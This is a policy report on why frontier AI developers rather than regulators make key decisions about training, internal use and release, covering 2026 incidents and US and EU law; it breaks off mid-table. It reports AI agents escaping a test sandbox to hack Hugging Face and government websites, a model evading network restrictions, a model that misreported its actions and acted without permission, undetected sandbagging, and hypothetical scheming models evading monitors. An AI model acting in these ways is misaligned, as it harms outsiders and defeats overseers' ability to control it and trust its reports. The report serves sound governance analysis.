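# Why private companies make the main decisions about frontier AI, and what limits regulators' reach

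## Which decisions are at stake, and which public bodies oversee them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify such models by the amount of computing power used to train them; California's law sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. They decide when to train a new model, what to use it for internally, whether to sell it and when to stop. Public bodies test some models by agreement with the developer, and a few recent laws require developers to publish documents and report serious incidents. As of early December 2026, neither US nor EU law requires a frontier developer to get a licence before training, using or releasing a model.

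A model can spend months inside a company before any customer sees it, and some of the most consequential decisions of 2026 were made during that period. Public debate tends to focus on release.

### From training run to retirement

The table lists the main decisions in the life of a frontier model. The developer makes every one of them. The last column covers US law and the EU's AI Act.

| Decision | What the developer settles | Must it tell a public body first? |
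|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Size, date, security of the computers | Not in the US. In the EU, it owes a notice once it knows the model will pass a computing threshold |
| Remove safeguards for research | Which refusals and filters to switch off, and where | No |
| Use the model internally | Which staff and which automated systems get it, and for what work | No, though California requires a published policy on internal use |
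| Give agents internet access | Which jobs can reach outside networks | No |
| Release | Date and customers | It needs no permission. California requires a public report by the release date; federal testing is voluntary |
| Restrict | Who gets the riskiest capabilities | No |
| Pause or resume | What stops, for how long, and what has to change first | No |
| Disclose an incident | What happened, whom to tell and when | Duties arise afterwards, and only for incidents that meet a legal definition |
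| Retire | When to withdraw the model | No |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good worked example because the company published four posts about it between 7 August and 3 September 2026, the day of its release.

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of data; in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision) broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then halted RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI needed no one else's agreement to restart that run, which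 it did on 28 August after putting in place security requirements it had written itself. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the restart in a single sentence.

Anthropic likewise moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and will wait longer if its security and alignment work (making a model behave as its developers intend) still falls short then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

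Researchers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its abilities, because they can't judge the quality of attack code that the model refuses to write. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). After later testing, the company believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the most important decision was how to set up an experiment, and no law required OpenAI to consult anyone about it.

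Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". External deployment means making the model available to customers or the public. Stix and colleagues note that an internal version may run with different safeguards and permissions, and that a developer can set it to work on AI research itself. For Astra, OpenAI added what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation, which the model must pass before any internal use (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI itself writes the test and decides what counts as a pass.

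Internet access is a separate decision, because an agent with an outside connection can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume. Until then, its monitoring had not covered every run with tools. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so when a developer decides how closely to watch its agents, it also decides how much research capacity to give up.

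A decision to deny a model access also doesn't always work. In September, another OpenAI model, which was not supposed to have internet access, found a flaw in the network settings during a test and got answers from an outside chatbot, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Release decisions usually refer to a safety framework, a company's own written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework. Under it, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

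- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person supplies only the high-level goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls. In a post on 1 September, it concluded that Astra was over the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the evaluation, judged the safeguards and chosen the release date.

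The framework still has some effect. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by some weeks. But a company can rewrite its own policy. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

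The government heard about Astra before the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay. The disclosure was indeed voluntary, as the administration was still working out a process for reviewing models before release. The companies it had briefed did not yet know how long a review would take or who would see the models.

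A developer can also release only some of a model's abilities. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through a programme named Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to refuse more requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk. Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not always report its actions honestly and sometimes acted without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a standard that OpenAI itself had set.

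Another decision is whom to tell when something goes wrong. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to four Australian government websites. The breach that Australia's prime minister revealed happened in June, according to The Korea Times, and his government learned of it in September through an email to a public mailbox. A reporting rule also achieves little until someone inside the company notices the incident, which can take time. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack about a week after it happened, according to Fortune.

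### Disclosure and verification

Information asymmetry here means that the company knows what models exist and what they can do, and the regulator does not. The regulator may not even know a model's name. Fortune reported on 1 September that an unreleased model that OpenAI had not publicly identified had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack.

Developers narrow the gap mainly by disclosure, which means publishing or handing over information they have selected and produced. The standard form is the system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the company publishes with the model. Verification, by contrast, means checking a company's claim using methods the company does not control.

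One of the Astra results shows the difference between disclosure and verification. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong in July, placed decoy targets around them in a simulation, and counted how often a model tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI disclosed these figures, but an outsider would need more than a system card can supply to verify them: both models with their cyber safeguards off, the simulated environment, and enough runs to find out whether the choice of tasks happened to favour the newer model.

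Disclosure still has value, especially when it is unflattering, because a company has little reason to invent findings that make it look bad. OpenAI also reported that Astra has more control than Sol over its written chain of thought, the reasoning that the company's monitors read, and that in adversarial tests Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. But outsiders cannot know whether the company left out other findings.

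California's frontier AI law lets companies choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies more power to check their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), attributes this design to the companies' holding much of the technical expertise. The checking is less developed than the disclosure, and Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

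### The public bodies and the laws

These bodies have some part in overseeing frontier developers:

- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US government's AI testing centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took its present name in 2026. It currently lacks a permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.
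- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a British government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US consumer protection and competition agency, and it can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices.
- State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the US states and can sue companies under state law; Florida's has sued OpenAI, and his demands include a bar on developing new models without additional safeguards.

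Four laws recur alongside them:

- The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by risk and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.
- SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
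- The RAISE Act is New York's similar law, in effect from January 2027.
- Illinois SB 315 is a third state law on the same pattern.

Congress has passed no counterpart. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Drugs, reactors and the dispute over AI

In the United States, a company must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration before it first tests a new drug on people. The agency can stop the trial, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must likewise license a commercial power reactor before anyone builds or runs it. Under similar rules, officials would have had to approve Astra before 3 September, and possibly before OpenAI's own staff could use it. Neither industry is a perfect match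 for AI. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for both, among other hazardous fields, but focused mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered closer to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

Whether AI should work like this is disputed, and the companies themselves are divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would let authorities block a model's release and also its training or use inside the company. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". President Trump has asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". Even SB 53, which requires no licenses, split the industry. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber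 of Progress among its opponents.

The case for delaying regulation rests partly on how little is known about which rules would work. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects to the secrecy of the current arrangement. He told the Associated Press that decisions with such consequences for the public "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

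A licensing agency would also need a test that AI systems must pass, just as drug regulators rely on clinical trials. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight.

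## Why a few companies make these decisions, and who decides inside them

Only a handful of organisations can assemble the money, chips, electricity, researchers and data that a frontier model requires. A government could still take legal authority over the decisions, as governments did with drugs and nuclear reactors, but its agency would start with much less of each of these resources than the companies it oversaw.

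### Money, chips and power

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Their capital spending in the third quarter was $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Not all of this pays for frontier models, since the four companies also rent computers to other customers and Amazon's total includes warehouses. OpenAI's budget is a closer measure of spending on frontier models. It has committed about $50 billion to computing power, or "compute", in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

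The OpenAI figure comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute. It also estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nearly all rented |
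| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Nearly all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own |

The largest single sites now draw as much electricity as a city. San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 megawatts, behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. By the end of the month, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The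 ranking is therefore uncertain, but the trend is clearer. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Commentators often say that companies own about 80% of the world's AI computing power. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, puts the share at "nearly 80 percent". The number probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled data on some 500 machines. Companies owned less than 40% of these machines' total performance in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025, when governments and universities owned about 15% and the rest had mixed ownership. The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so the worldwide share is less certain than the claim suggests. If the 80% figure is wrong, it is probably too low, because governments publicise their machines more readily than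 companies do.

A private share of 80% doesn't show how many companies hold it, but Epoch AI has better evidence on that. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Owning chips is different from using them to build frontier models, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that all five developers in the table together probably used less than half. There is plenty of AI hardware elsewhere, but other organisations lack a million chips' worth of it under the direction of one research group.

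Renting also makes OpenAI and Anthropic dependent on a few suppliers, some of which compete with them. SpaceXAI, for instance, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Public computing, researchers and data

Publicly owned supercomputers led the field until recently. Pilz and colleagues list Frontier, a US government system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as the top AI supercomputer in June 2023. Frontier cost about $600 million, while the first Colossus, which led in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion.

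The US government is building larger systems. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and the smaller Equinox, with 10,000. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes both as still in early development. Even if each Blackwell chip counts as two or three H100s, Solstice would be at most about a fifth the size of Colossus 2. It is also meant for scientific research, so a regulator that wanted to test frontier models on it would have to compete with physicists and biologists for time.

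University researchers have fewer resources. The National AI Research Resource, a public-private programme that gives US academics access to computing and data, reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports a federal award of $35 million over five years for the programme's new operations centre, which will coordinate suppliers and support users. Academics can also rent chips from cloud companies, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips is prohibitively expensive.

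Industry made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities working without a company made one. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba together made 42. The hand-picked "notable" category includes many models that are not at the frontier, so these figures if anything understate the concentration there.

The evidence on researchers is more mixed. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that 62.75% of those in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024 and 31.59% to academia. The number of new AI PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of the growth went to academia. The share entering government, the most discouraging figure for regulators, has stayed below 5% since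 2010.

Data and user feedback are harder to measure, partly because the leading developers no longer publish the size of their training sets. OpenAI has around a billion users, and it trains on the conversations of ChatGPT consumers who do not opt out. Those conversations show how its models perform in ordinary use, and a newcomer cannot easily buy a similar record. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better infrastructure, which yields more capable systems, which attract more users and investment.

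A model's performance doesn't depend on scale alone. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Its developers achieved this by carefully selecting and cleaning their data. A public body could probably build useful models this way, but it would still need access to a company's model to find out what that model can do.

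### Who can overrule a chief executive

In each of these companies, the board of directors can in theory dismiss the chief executive. The important difference between the companies is who chooses the board.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, which builds OpenAI's models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under the structure adopted in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

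The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop this restructuring. They let it proceed on conditions, including these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own criteria.
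- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the foundation had to have at least two directors with no seat there.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power is the clearest check that any of these companies has written into its governance. But it explicitly covers only releases, and the most dangerous work may happen months earlier. The people who held this power were also close to those running the company. When the new structure took effect, every foundation director except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, and one of them was its chief executive, Sam Altman.

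The conditions also have not given California all the information it wants. In November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it had tested its models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office complained that the company had not answered "detailed questions" about other possible incidents.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the directors. Anthropic designed the Trust's share of the board to grow to a majority. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei, but directors they have chosen could vote to do so. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic published a prospectus for a stock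 market listing in late October 2026, as Business Standard notes, so new investors may soon acquire some of the shareholder votes.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, has the final say at the company because his special shares carry ten votes each and give him roughly 60% of the total vote. He can replace any director who opposes him. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed a rule of one vote per share, but he has had enough votes to defeat these proposals.

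Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no outside shareholders of its own. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control about half of the votes. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected the proposal.

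The best-known attempt to overrule a frontier developer's chief executive came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not keep the company running unless employees and investors accepted the decision. There is no public record of a frontier developer's board overruling its chief executive on a particular training run or release.

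### How companies used their discretion in 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the previous version, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust, so the directors could have refused. California had no power to block the change, because SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

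Less than two months later, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to selected providers of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stresses that no regulator could have demanded this restriction or prevented a general release. The EU had rules for such models, but its power to enforce them began only in August. Only Anthropic's board and, in practice, the cloud companies whose computers Anthropic depends on could have stopped a general release.

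Within weeks, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos despite the restriction. A company that limits a release is also promising to control who has access, and outsiders have few ways to check beforehand whether it can.

OpenAI's pauses in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, followed a similar pattern. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse those decisions. Outsiders had no say, so only the board could have overruled the leadership by prolonging the pauses or ending them early.

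In late September, OpenAI went further and paused training, testing and other tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause put OpenAI at a disadvantage because its competitors could carry on working. Restarting depended on OpenAI's own confidence, and the public had no agreed measure of when that condition would be met.

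OpenAI made a more ordinary product decision that month when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for missing the company's own standard. If managers had wanted to release the model anyway, the Safety and Security Committee could have blocked them. But neither customers nor the government could have required OpenAI to release it, and an investor who disliked the decision could do little except sell.

Investors pressure these companies about money. Business Standard reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value the day after their third-quarter results, and attributed the falls to worries about AI. Alphabet and Meta are turning to shareholders for more capital. This pressure may slow data centre construction, but it could also push a company to release models sooner, to show a return on the data centres already built.

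### The case for company control, and the reply

The strongest reason to leave these decisions with companies is that they know the most about their models. They built the models, they employ many of the people able to test them, and they see the results first. Anthropic recognised the danger in Mythos before the public knew the model existed. An agency with few specialists might have approved Mythos, or might have spent months blocking a harmless model.

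Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI stopped training without a hearing or a formal finding, on evidence that a court might have considered weak. Under a licensing system, a company might have to wait for officials to approve every significant change to a model, and it might hesitate to report a worrying result if it could lose its licence by doing so.

Some people also fear giving the state control over a very powerful technology. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". They compare AI to cars, which society made safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. The fear of government control is plausible. In early 2026, the US Defense Department fell out with Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance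 or fully autonomous weapons. A government with the power to license models could use it to punish such a refusal. Hatheway, who wants much more outside scrutiny, also objects to a review run by intelligence agencies with help from the companies.

Each of these arguments supports only partial company control. Companies' expertise is a reason for them to run the tests, but someone else could judge the results, as happens with new drugs. Hatheway proposes a network of independent research institutes, with their own computers and stable funding, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. This would spread the expertise without handing it to the security services, though someone would have to pay for the institutes and companies would have to give them access.

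The need for speed is a good reason not to make companies wait for permission at every step. It is a weaker reason to deny regulators the power to stop a company, because the company could still stop sooner on its own. Companies can also be slow. OpenAI took about a week to learn of the Hugging Face attack.

When Altman and Pachocki write about distributing power, they are describing who gets to use AI. Even if a billion people use a model, a few executives can still decide when to train the next one, and the users have no say in what safeguards it needs. Seat belts became standard in cars largely because governments required them.

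The events of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI held back valuable models although no law required it, which is evidence against the idea that companies will release anything that sells. But Anthropic based its February policy change on the view that a company shouldn't stop if its rivals are close behind. If that view is correct, a developer's restraint depends on its competitors, and only a rule that binds all of them could make stopping viable in a close race.

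Just Security proposes a rule of this kind, under which a regulator would test a model before its release and could pause the release if the danger crossed a set threshold. Governments could enforce this through the supply of computing power, since few firms make advanced chips or rent out large numbers of them. To protect innovation, the regulator would have no say over training or internal testing and would step in only when the developer wanted to offer the model widely. That limit makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it also means the regulator would have had no power to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which began in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

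## When legal duties begin: models used inside the company before release

Most AI law treats a model as a product, and product-safety rules usually start to apply when a company offers the product for sale. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the EU AI Act this way, along with laws in South Korea and Vietnam and proposed laws in Canada and Brazil.

There are good reasons for legal duties to begin when a model enters the market. The release happens on a public date, and people outside the company then begin to depend on the product. Regulators have leverage because a sales ban would cost the company money, and research stays free of paperwork. The EU also has a constitutional reason, because the AI Act rests mainly on the Union's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. A model that only its developer's staff can use has not obviously entered any market.

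Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that frontier AI laws have inherited three assumptions from product regulation: that development and use are separate phases, that danger comes from use outside the company, and that legal duties should begin when a product enters the market. These assumptions are reasonable for a product like a kettle, which isn't used until it is sold, but not for a frontier model that the company already uses internally before release.

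### What can go wrong before release

Internally, companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they train to comply with any request. Kwon and Casper list extra permissions an internal model may have, including access to the company's private code, the ability to launch training runs, and control over other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions, so a single insider could redirect it towards something harmful, deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

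Companies have a strong commercial incentive to use models for AI research because human researchers are scarce and expensive. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that, by its own measurements, it had done so.

In a primer from Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. One is loss of control through a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company gave such a model research work, the model could gain access to more computers and influence the training of its successors while its visible results looked fine. The company might even have assigned it the safety research meant to detect such scheming.

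The other danger is a concentration of power. If a company's models speed up its research, it gets better models, which speed up the research further and widen its lead over competitors. Stix and colleagues suggest that this could happen without outsiders noticing and could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They also expect some companies to release less as competition intensifies, so a model might be used only inside the company and never become subject to duties that begin at release.

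Both were hypothetical scenarios when the primer appeared in April 2025, and it offered little evidence on actual internal use. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the more modest claim that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

### Unclear scope, fixed dates and missing information

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, and found three gaps that recur in different forms.

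One problem is that it can be unclear which internal uses the laws cover. When a model writes training code for its developer, it does useful work, and the developer also learns how to improve it. The company can describe this activity as either operation or research, which the laws often treat differently. A narrow definition of research could burden ordinary experiments, while a broad one would let a company label almost anything research.

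Assessments can also miss later changes, because they describe a model on a particular date. Companies tend to sell models in stable versions because customers dislike sudden changes. They have less reason to keep an internal model stable. They can fine-tune it (train it further on selected data), connect it to new tools, or make several copies and develop each one separately.

Small changes can add up without triggering a reporting rule. Suppose a developer promises to report any update that raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by at least five percentage points. Weekly updates that each add two points would never trigger a report, even though they would raise the rate from 10% to 44% in 17 weeks. Comparing each version with the last one reported would solve this problem, but the developer would still do the measuring.

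The hardest gap for regulators to close is missing information. When a company releases a model, customers complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. None of this happens when a model is used only inside the company. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants who can see monitoring data in real time.

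The lack of information also creates a circular problem. Regulators normally establish that a law covers an activity, then demand documents, then judge whether the company has complied. But whether a law covers an internal model may depend on how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and how employees use it. The company holds these facts, and the regulator cannot demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

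This circular problem is less severe for the leading developers than for an unknown newcomer, because regulators already know about companies such as OpenAI. Leaks and incidents can also supply missing facts. Finding out about a particular model is the more serious difficulty. New York requires large frontier developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. An official with strong powers to request documents may therefore still not know which ones to request.

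### The American definitions

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Sharing it with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. Internal use is therefore not deployment, and California wrote separate duties for it. Kwon and Casper found nearly identical wording in the RAISE Act when they read both texts in January 2026. A large developer must do the following:

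- In its published safety framework, explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- Review its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".
- Send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- State in any report of a serious incident whether internal use was involved.

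Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to hours of use, how many employees use the model, how many company systems it can reach, or how much the company relies on its work. Ten researchers who use a model to design its successor might account for little of the company's computing but much of its risk.

The missing definition of "extensive" internal use affects when a company has to review the risks before going further. It matters less for the quarterly summaries, which must cover internal use whether or not it is extensive. The summaries need not include the underlying test results, however, so officials have to rely on the company's account. SB 53 also lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, and the developer decides which modifications to a model are substantial enough to require new disclosures.

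The RAISE Act has a narrower geographic scope. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only in California.

Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the US and the EU, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could be read to mean more than public or commercial release. California and New York have since ruled out that reading in their own laws by defining the word narrowly, although the separate duties on internal use cover some of what the broader reading would have included.

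The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require covered developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on request. Covered developers include anyone developing an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. But the bill prohibits only deployment without compliance, and it defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its model in-house could therefore owe the department cooperation without facing the prohibition. Kwon and Casper think a company could operate like this for years unless an employee reported it or it eventually released the model.

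### The European definitions

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus the software that lets people use it. Duties for AI systems can begin when a company places one on the market or puts it into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" in the EU. But the scope clause for general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market.

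Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that most serious internal use would qualify, because a company has to connect a model to tools and infrastructure before the model can do much work. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies against assuming that models they keep in-house are outside the Act's scope.

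But the route has several weak points. Recital 97 also exempts "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to third parties, if they don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim that automated research fits this exemption, though the Commission could reply that research on the next commercial model is essential to the business. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties on their own. And a company whose researchers all work in California can argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

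Two research exemptions add to the uncertainty:

- Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read this narrowly. It would cover a model that researchers build in order to study deception, for example, but not one that speeds up commercial development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, this exemption ends when employees start using the system for real work. Otherwise it can last until release.

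Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out ways to comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including after significant changes in its computing power or tools. But they choose their own risk tiers and largely decide when a change is big enough to undermine an earlier safety case.

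The Code cannot extend the Act to a model the Act does not cover. Developers also do not have to submit the Code's detailed Model Reports, which contain test results, until they place a model on the market. Before then, the AI Office mainly sees the developer's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The most significant change, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

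### One model from January to June

In a hypothetical case, a large Californian developer already sells models in New York and the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. It finishes training a new frontier model in January 2027, just after the RAISE Act takes effect. From February the model automates research, and employees fine-tune it every week. The company releases it in June.

The table assumes the state laws still contain the provisions Kwon and Casper described. The federal column shows what would happen if Congress passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the version they read.

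| Stage | California and New York | EU | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Safety framework already public. New York registration, if any of the work is there | Notice to the Commission once the developer knows that the model will exceed 10^25 operations | Hand over materials on request |
| Training ends, January | No new duty | No new duty under the Act. The Code calls for continuing risk assessment | Same duty |
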